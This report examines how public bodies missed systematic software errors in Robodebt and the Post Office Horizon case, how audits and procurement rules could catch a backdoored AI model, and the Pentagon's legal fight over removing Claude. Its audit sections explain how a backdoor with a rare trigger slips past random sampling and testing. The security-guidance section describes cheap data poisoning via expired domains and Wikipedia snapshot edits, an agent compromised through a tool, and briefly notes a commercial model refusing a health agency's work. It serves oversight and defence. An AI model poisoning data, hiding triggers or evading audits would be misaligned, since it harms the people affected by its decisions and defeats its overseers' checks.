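For years before Robodebt, DHS had compared its records with tax data, and staff had used a discrepancy as a reason to look into a case. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and if the recipient couldn't clear the matter up, they asked the employer for details. Robodebt started with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, when it began sending 20,000 notices a week. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

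In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter. Many had moved, or no longer checked an account they had used years earlier. DHS could therefore have expected the software to average most people's income by default. By 27 January 2017, the software had done this for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Five years of warnings

The first legal warning came before the scheme existed. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, took legal advice on the idea in November 2014 and raised its concerns with DHS in early 2015, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The Royal Commission's overview also describes the later warnings.

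| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS's own lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet in March 2015 doesn't mention averaging and says no new law is needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and welfare groups report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme, and averaging continues |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | DHS corrects those people's cases and keeps averaging everyone else's income |
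| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors say there is no legal basis for a debt that a recipient is challenging in court | DHS recalculates that debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and seeks a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged data alone cannot establish a debt | The government settles a second court case and, in November, stops relying on averaging alone |

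In 2017, an independent check of the scheme by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, made matters worse. DSS gave him new in-house advice that supported averaging, and produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. Officials then told him, falsely, that DHS had changed the process to meet the earlier concerns. He concluded in April that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics from then on.

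The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had intentionally misled the DSS staff who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The commission cleared four other people, including a former minister, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because too little of the evidence against them would be admissible in a criminal court.

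In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund the debts. This meant repaying $746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off debts that came to $1.751 billion in total. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier paper calling for the Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, of whom some 381,000 had faced demands to pay. (All these sums are in Australian dollars.)

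### From a shortfall to a conviction

The Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in 1999. Horizon kept the accounts of branches run by subpostmasters, who are usually self-employed. If it recorded that a branch should be holding £23,000 and the subpostmaster counted £20,000, she appeared to have lost or taken £3,000. Even if a software fault had produced the higher figure and no money was missing, the Post Office treated the difference as hers to repay and could prosecute her for theft or false accounting.

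Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* dates the convictions to between 1999 and 2015. The prosecutors included the Post Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, whose staff now use Copilot. With the Post Office's help, the department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that reviews of those cases were still under way in late July 2026.

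A rule of evidence helped the prosecutors. Harris (2025), writing for a law firm, explains that until 2000, a court in England and Wales could admit computer evidence only if someone established that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster would have struggled to produce such evidence because she had only a branch terminal and her own paperwork, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the fault reports and the engineers.

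According to DIGIT, the government attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to question and disclose evidence about Horizon, not to the presumption. Probable Futures, an academic project, argues that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that a system is reliable, because subpostmasters were unable to rebut the presumption. Both explanations can be true, since the presumption meant that prosecutors did not have to prove that Horizon worked, and the disclosure failures denied defendants the evidence they needed to challenge it.

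The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the rule. Simply reversing it could be burdensome, because a prosecutor might have to prove that a phone was working before using a text message from it. Computer Weekly reported that the ministry had raised the possibility of treating messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates. It is unclear whether the law will change.

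No court examined the system's reliability at length until 2018, when 555 former subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court together. In December 2019, about twenty years after Horizon was introduced, the judge ruled that faults in the system had caused false shortfalls.

A public inquiry then heard 298 witnesses over 226 days (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide. It also found that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty. The second volume had been delayed until September 2026 at the earliest, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* called even that date "deeply unlikely".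 The police are waiting for the inquiry to finish before they recommend charges.

Compensation has moved faster. In October 2025, the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* addressed a recommendation that ministers explain what they meant by "full and fair" redress. The inquiry thought claimants should get what a civil court would award them. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of claims by 30 September 2026. In October, the department set a deadline of 31 July 2027 for people with overturned convictions to apply. It also announced a new review, due to open in November, for people who believe they accepted too little,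 and an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon. The advisory firm Kroll concluded in 2024 that one such program, Capture, which dates from 1992, was probably faulty too.

### Why the errors lasted

In both cases, the public body made the citizen prove that the computer was wrong. Robodebt recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had closed. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and DHS had left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Failing to respond counted against them. British bank customers had faced a similar problem when their bank insisted that a thief must have known their PIN.

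People who proved their case at the tribunal helped only themselves, because DHS followed the orders for each individual but disregarded the reasoning, which applied to everyone. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, and the department never appealed them to the next level, so they stayed out of public view. The Royal Commission found that this protected DSS from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

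The manager of the appeals branch had not read one of the key rulings of 2017. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That may be true, but the department was a party to the Robodebt cases and could see from those alone that it kept losing on the same point.

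The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended creating a system to alert senior officials to significant rulings and publishing important first-level decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies with many tribunal cases, including Services Australia, the successor to DHS. All four shared lessons from rulings to some extent, but only two had an agency-wide plan for this, and the agencies made little use of cases they had settled before a ruling. In October 2024, DSS announced that it would apply its own interpretation of the law when reviewing another group of debts, which were affected by a practice called income apportionment. A tribunal decision two months earlier had cast doubt on DSS's method.

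Officials also had reasons not to investigate. Robodebt's expected savings were already in the government's budget, and ministers had publicly defended the scheme. DHS hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help improve it but never took delivery of the firm's critical report, and the law firm's 2018 draft advice was never finalised. At the Post Office, admitting that Horizon had shown false shortfalls in one branch would have raised doubts about every earlier conviction that relied on the system. An office with a suspect AI model would have similar reasons not to investigate, because if it confirmed the problem it would have to reopen past decisions and pay to replace the model.

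### How a targeted error would differ

Robodebt and Horizon are poor guides to how soon anyone would notice a backdoor, because both errors were systematic. Robodebt's income averaging repeatedly produced false debts under the same conditions, and newspapers were reporting many examples by January 2017. In both cases, there were enough victims to find one another, hire lawyers and sue. Correction was delayed because officials refused to act on the evidence they had.

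A backdoor that affected 100 people across a country would produce no such pattern in the press. A victim might win her appeal and never learn that anyone else had the same experience, and the officials who corrected her case would have done nothing dishonest. The two scandals are therefore better evidence about what happens after someone complains. One difference could work in the public's favour. An outside attacker gives officials someone else to blame, so they might defend the system less stubbornly than they defended a scheme of their own design. (This is an inference, and officials who had chosen or approved the model might still prefer silence.)

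The remedies differ as well. The Royal Commission recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. That would have exposed Robodebt quickly, since anyone who understood the benefit rules could have seen the error in dividing by 26. Publishing a language model's weights would not help in the same way, because nobody can read them and scans can miss a backdoor. The commission also recommended considering whether to give a body the power to audit automated decisions. To audit a language model, that body would have to rely heavily on checking the model's decisions.

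### What a random audit would find

Suppose a public body makes 1,000,000 decisions a year with a compromised model, and the trigger appears in one case in 10,000, so the attacker changes 100 decisions. Auditors choose 2% of all decisions at random and read each of those 20,000 files in full. On average, their sample will include 2 of the altered decisions. Each altered decision has a 98% chance of being left out, so the chance that all 100 are left out is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The auditors therefore have about an 87% chance of reading at least one.

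Auditors could still easily miss the attack, because the model also makes ordinary mistakes. If it gets 3% of cases wrong without any attack, the sample will contain about 600 of those errors. That number typically varies by about 24 between samples by chance, so 2 extra errors would not noticeably change the error rate. The auditors would correct all the errors and report that the model was wrong about 3% of the time. To suspect an attack, they would have to notice that two of the roughly 600 files had something in common, such as the same odd phrase in a letter.

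This changes if a second model, from another supplier, decides the same million cases without access to the first model's answers, and auditors read only the files on which the two disagree. The table is based on three assumptions: every decision is a yes or a no, the second model also makes ordinary errors in 3% of cases, and the auditors always recognise the right answer.

| Which 20,000 files the auditors read | Altered decisions found | First model's ordinary errors found |
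|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all decisions | 2 | 600 |
| A random sample of disagreements, if the two systems' errors are unrelated | about 33 | about 10,000 |
| Almost all disagreements, if the systems share two-thirds of their errors | about 97 | about 10,000 |

If the errors are unrelated, the systems disagree on about 58,000 cases. These include about 97 of the 100 altered decisions, since the second system gets the other 3 wrong by itself. Auditors who read 20,000 of the disagreements find about 33 altered decisions, compared with 2 when they read the same number of cases at random. There are still 300 ordinary errors for every altered decision, but a phrase that appears in 33 files is much easier to notice than one that appears in 2.

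Real systems probably make many of the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for any of them. If they share two-thirds of their errors, those errors don't show up as disagreements. Only about 20,000 disagreements remain, and the auditors can read nearly all of them. These contain roughly one altered decision for every 100 ordinary errors.

Comparing two systems does not reveal mistakes that both make. A second system that averaged the same tax data would have produced the same false debts as Robodebt. An office would still need to read some files at random, even if the comparison finds far more altered decisions than random reading does. The comparison also fails if both models contain the same backdoor. It suits decisions better than summaries, because two untampered summaries of the same bundle will differ in wording and often in what they leave out.

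### Whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

The table's figures are for auditors who never make mistakes, but real reviewers may accept a wrong answer because a computer produced it, a tendency called automation bias. If auditors checking the random sample overlooked half of the altered decisions in it, their chance of catching at least one would fall from 87% to about 63%.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is the closest recent experiment to a test of officials. It compared how members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to an AI system whose advice was sometimes wrong. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9%. These seem to be percentages of all trials, including those with correct advice, so people who received wrong advice probably followed it more often than this. The cadets'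 lower figure is encouraging, but they are trainee officers and do not process hundreds of similar claims a week.

The experiment tested whether people act on wrong information, but not whether they notice missing information, as a caseworker would need to when a summary leaves out the employer's note.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting them took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In the benefits office, correcting a summary takes far more work than accepting it.

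Experts doing their own jobs may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact count is uncertain. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none tested experts on tasks like those in their real work, and three others with such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the advice properly.

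This is good news for public bodies if their reviewers have the time and a reason to check, but expertise doesn't fully protect against wrong output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It also cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back to their old habits. Reviewers who ignore a model avoid its errors, but their office then gains little from buying it.

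None of these studies tested benefits caseworkers, and none used a model that someone had altered to mislead its reviewers. An attacker could choose cases in which the false answer looks plausible, so the error rates from these experiments may be too low. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by deciding each sampled case from the original documents before they see the model's answer.

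## Removing Claude from the US Defense Department

In 2026, the US Defense Department set out to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from all its systems within 180 days. The decision came out of a dispute that began over contract terms. Nobody showed that anyone had tampered with Claude, and the department did not claim that its own audit for malicious changes had found any. But the removal is rare evidence of how long a public body takes to replace a model that its staff already rely on, and the lawsuits that followed tested when a supplier's power over its own model counts as a security risk.

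### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

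Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. According to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the department replied that the law already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and its own policies already restricted autonomous weapons, so it did not need to promise a company anything in writing.

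On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

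The Defense Department completed the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Michael then emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order also covered contractors' work for the department.

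### Replacing a model that staff rely on

Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude on secure military networks. A source close to the company, quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, said that installing a different model can take minutes. Replacing everything connected to Claude takes much longer.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software in certain places, summarised information and could not launch a weapon. Engineers still had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only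 large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks, so the department may have had no approved alternative ready.

Staff also had to adapt. Those who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to check, and some had built their own workflows around it. A new model makes different mistakes, which reviewers may be slow to notice.

Some civilian agencies cut off access much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But blocking a model is easier than replacing its work. At the Department of Health and Human Services, managers told staff three days after the order to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency that kept a list of everything that depended on each model would already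 have had some of this information.

Contractors also had to work out what counted as using Claude. The National Law Review explains that the relevant contract clause prohibits using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers an accounting system that contains Claude, or a general software tool used by employees who also do government work. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, but according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they do not have to remove its products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

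Trade associations told the California court that their members were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government. They also had no clear guidance on products that contained work Claude had already helped to produce. With a compromised model, someone would have to review all the work it left behind. (This is an inference, since nobody found anything wrong with Claude's work.)

Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude. Two sources told CBS News that it had used the model in its strikes on Iran, which began the weekend after Trump's order. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was demanding its services while barring contractors from using them. A department at war may be unable to switch off even a tool it distrusts, so continued use does not prove that officials had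 no real concerns. A hospital or benefits office that found a backdoor in its model could also have to choose between using a model it distrusts and going without one.

In June 2026, three to four months after the removal order, Michael said that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, MeriTalk reported. He said models from OpenAI and Google were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. The two-thirds figure is the department's own, and it is unclear whether it refers to systems, users or something else.

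The courts did not stop the removal. On 26 March, the California court temporarily blocked the government's orders against Anthropic but left the department free to change suppliers. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war.

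MeriTalk gives the final deadline as 29 September and Mondaq as 30 September. Both dates are about four weeks past the 180-day mark from the March order. There appears to be no public confirmation that the department had finished by December 2026, and no published figure for the cost to the government. According to TechSpot, Anthropic said it had lost or faced delays to contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

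The department had some advantages that another public body might lack. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, rival companies were eager to take over, and nobody had to investigate past decisions or preserve evidence of an attack. A small office with a compromised model and an uncooperative supplier could find removal harder, even with far fewer systems to change.

### Whether Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery

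Michael warned in his risk assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with detailed declarations from two executives, and the government offered no evidence to contradict them.

According to these declarations, Anthropic only hands over the model, either to the department or to a main contractor. After that, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude test the new model on prompts resembling real tasks before approving it.

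An agency that uses a supplier's commercial service may have less protection from the supplier's choices. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025, this version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. There was no sign of malice, but the company's choices had interfered with the agency's work.

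The government's argument changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that access after delivery was not the department's "true concern". They argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a new version before delivering it, regardless of the contract.

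The later argument is much stronger technically, because a model with a backdoor can pass any test that doesn't include the trigger. The California court accepted the department's tests as adequate because the government had offered no evidence otherwise. That was a reasonable way to decide the case, but it does not show that such tests would catch a hidden change.

However, every supplier poses the same risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The department also decides when to install updates, so it could avoid a suspect one by keeping its current version, though it would miss any improvements. This offers less protection if the approved version has already been altered.

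### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Each statute defines a supply chain risk differently, and only one requires an "adversary".

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
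| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Less drastic measures | Nothing showed that the department had considered any | The department could choose a "clean break" |
| Prior notice to Anthropic | The Constitution required it | A chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

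In California, Judge Rita Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not at openly insisting on contract terms.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology when they announced the measures. The government's records showed no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Lin thought that a contract offer in March, and later talks about using Anthropic's new Mythos model, were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The department had also broken its own rules by letting Michael write the risk assessment, which was the job of the under secretary for intelligence. But Lin rejected Anthropic's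 claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view in *Anthropic PBC v. Department of War*, No. 26-1049. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Mondaq notes that the majority found a risk even if Anthropic could not reach the model after delivery, because restrictions added in training are already in the model when it arrives.

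Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked the hostile motive required by § 3252. But the two courts disagreed about why the department had acted. The majority in Washington found no link between the designation and Anthropic's views on AI safety, partly because the department had kept pursuing a deal after the company published those views. Lin had used the continued negotiations as evidence against the government.

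Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it comes at the end of a statutory list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. The National Law Review goes further and suggests that the ruling could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or one that can send out updates. No court has ruled on these examples.

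With both rulings in effect, the department can use § 4713 to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it cannot rely on the § 3252 designation. Lin also ruled that eight other agencies had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Anthropic's products on Trump's orders.

### Open restrictions and hidden changes

The department has a good argument that does not depend on sabotage. Commanders who plan an operation around a model need to know that it will carry out every lawful task they give it. If the supplier has trained it to refuse some of those tasks, the commanders may find out when they have no time to find another tool. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026)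 argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this kind of control creates. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, sided with the department.

This argument is stronger because models are hard to inspect, so the department has to rely partly on the supplier's honesty. A hidden change might leave no evidence, so the department can reasonably ask for more than a record with no known problems.

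Anthropic's best reply is that it had stated its restrictions openly, and that they were already in the contract while the department was vetting the company and praising its model. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the usage policy, because it could not see or control what the department did with Claude. Every supplier also shapes its model's behaviour through training, so a definition that covers all such training does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones. If the department did not like the terms, it could end the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

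A supplier planning sabotage would have had good reason to accept the department's terms without objecting. If the department treats open disagreement as a warning sign, it could therefore miss the more dangerous company and teach honest ones to keep quiet about their concerns. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about risks.

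The two sides' claims about control can both be true, because Anthropic could have decided during training what Claude will refuse to do even if it cannot change the model after delivery. A buyer can ask about a restriction that the supplier has disclosed, test for it and plan around it, but has no such opportunity with a hidden change. The D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 covers both disclosed restrictions and hidden changes, while Lin's reading of § 3252 covers only hostile acts, which are usually hidden. Section 4713, the broader law, gives the government more power to act before there is evidence of tampering, but a designation under it is weak evidence that anyone has tampered with the model.

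Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers almost every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

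## What governments require of the AI systems they buy

Excluding a supplier, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic, is a last resort. A government can also set conditions before it buys a model and keep checking compliance afterwards. No public body has to follow the most detailed recommended conditions aimed at compromised models. The binding US rules are mostly about other things, such as political neutrality, and the EU's binding rule on AI security does not apply until December 2027.

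### Advice from the security agencies

Three guides by security agencies deal with compromised AI. None sets up inspections or carries a penalty, and they affect a supplier only if a customer copies the advice into a contract.

The US National Security Agency wrote the earliest of these documents, *AI Data Security* (2025), with its domestic counterpart CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It explains how cheaply an outsider can poison training data. Some public training sets are only lists of web addresses, so developers get whatever is at those addresses when they download the data. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put up new content. About $1,000 is often enough for effective poisoning, and $60 would be enough for one well-known dataset. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so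 that developers copy the edit before anyone removes it. By one estimate, this could affect as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

The agencies advise people who compile such lists to attach a cryptographic hash to each item, so that developers can discard anything that has changed. This works against the expired addresses, but not for text collected fresh from the open web, which has no earlier version to compare it with. The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign that with 250 poisoned documents in its training set, because it would not know about them. The agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

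Two of their tips look weak in light of later experiments. One is to add clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. But extra clean data did not weaken the attack in the experiment with 250 documents, or in SilentCall, the backdoor that uploaded users' credentials. The other is to look at how quickly the model gets worse, since a gradual decline probably means it is just out of date, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. But a backdoor that alters two summaries a week would cause no visible change.

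The second guide covers the whole AI supply chain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published it alone in October 2025. Agencies from seven other countries joined for an expanded edition in March 2026, which New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) released as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The agencies advise organisations to keep a register of approved model versions and to test each new version before adding it. They also suggest contract terms, such as a right to audit the supplier, continuity of service and a duty to report incidents on discovery. Such terms protect only customers, so a reporting clause would not have helped Services Australia, which had not bought the agent that broke into its Medicare portal. The agent was part of OpenAI's internal testing.

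The third guide is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which has five co-authors, including CISA and the NSA. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Its example is an invented purchasing agent with wide access to an organisation's finance systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews the agent's permissions after the first day, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The activity looks normal in the logs because it comes from a trusted agent, so discovery takes longer.

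To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task needs, limiting it to an approved list of tools and versions, and preventing it from writing to its own logs. They say a person should approve any action that is hard to reverse, and that people should decide which actions those are rather than leaving it to the agent. They concede that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

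By June 2026, a month after this guide came out, staff at the US Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Those agents may all be doing low-risk work, but the guide does not require anyone to show that they are.

### What each control can prove

A valid signature on a model file shows that someone with the supplier's private key signed that exact file. It doesn't show what happened to the file before it was signed. The agencies acknowledge this limit in NCSC-NZ's edition of the supply-chain guide. In October 2026, LiteLLM's release process put a valid signature on a package that contained malware. Checking signatures is still worth the small effort because it detects changes made to the file between the supplier and the office.

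The agencies also suggest reproducible builds, in which the user assembles the product from published components and checks that the result matches the supplier's version. For ordinary software, this can expose tampering in the supplier's release process. For a large language model, the office would have to repeat the training at roughly the original cost. Two training runs also rarely give identical weights unless engineers control every source of randomness. Even a perfect match would not rule out poisoned data, since both runs would use the same data.

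A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components. The AI version also includes details such as the sources of the training data and the model's known limitations. An inventory lists only what the supplier has declared, and it doesn't show whether any of it is sound. It is most useful after someone else discovers a problem. If Hugging Face found that a popular model had been altered, an office with a good inventory could find out the same day whether any of its systems derived from that model.

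A complete list of a product's components can still omit a tool that matters to its security. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy while building their library but did not ship Trivy to customers, so a list of LiteLLM's components would not normally have included it.

Suppose a benefits office that handles 2,000 claims a week tests a model on 3,000 past claims and finds no altered summaries. If the model altered one summary in a thousand at random, the chance of finding none in 3,000 would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The office can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, but a rate just below that would still mean almost two altered summaries a week. The result also applies only to claims like the ones tested, so it can't rule out a trigger that none of them contained.

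**Restricted permissions** limit what an agent can do, even when the office cannot tell whether the model is compromised. An agent without access to the payments system cannot approve a payment, even if a backdoor, a hidden instruction in a letter or a plain mistake leads it to try. Defences against prompt injection that separate reading from acting rely on the same principle. Neither measure stops a model from leaving the employer's note out of its summary.

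*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) makes a similar division, based on what existing security standards cover. Access controls, encryption and monitoring already address many of the risks to AI data, so governments do not need new rules for those. Sherman singles out two exceptions, poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. Encrypting a poisoned dataset, for example, does not remove the poisoned data.

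### Binding rules in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for US federal agencies, has used strong contract terms, but for a different purpose. Its memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025 requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must put these requirements into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones before extending them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), OMB wants the terms to count towards eligibility and payment, and to let an agency terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a known breach. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the terms there too. The Defense Department issued templates for its own buyers in October 2026 and, according to Harper's *Pentagon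 issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), sent them to acquisition leaders.

Agencies check compliance mainly through suppliers' documents. A company that resells another developer's model may have to disclose what it has added, including standing instructions, filters and further training. This could also help security, because the agency could compare the delivered system with the changes the reseller disclosed. But OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, as Edwards (2026) notes in *White House AI Action Plan*. Without the weights, an agency can judge the model only by its behaviour.

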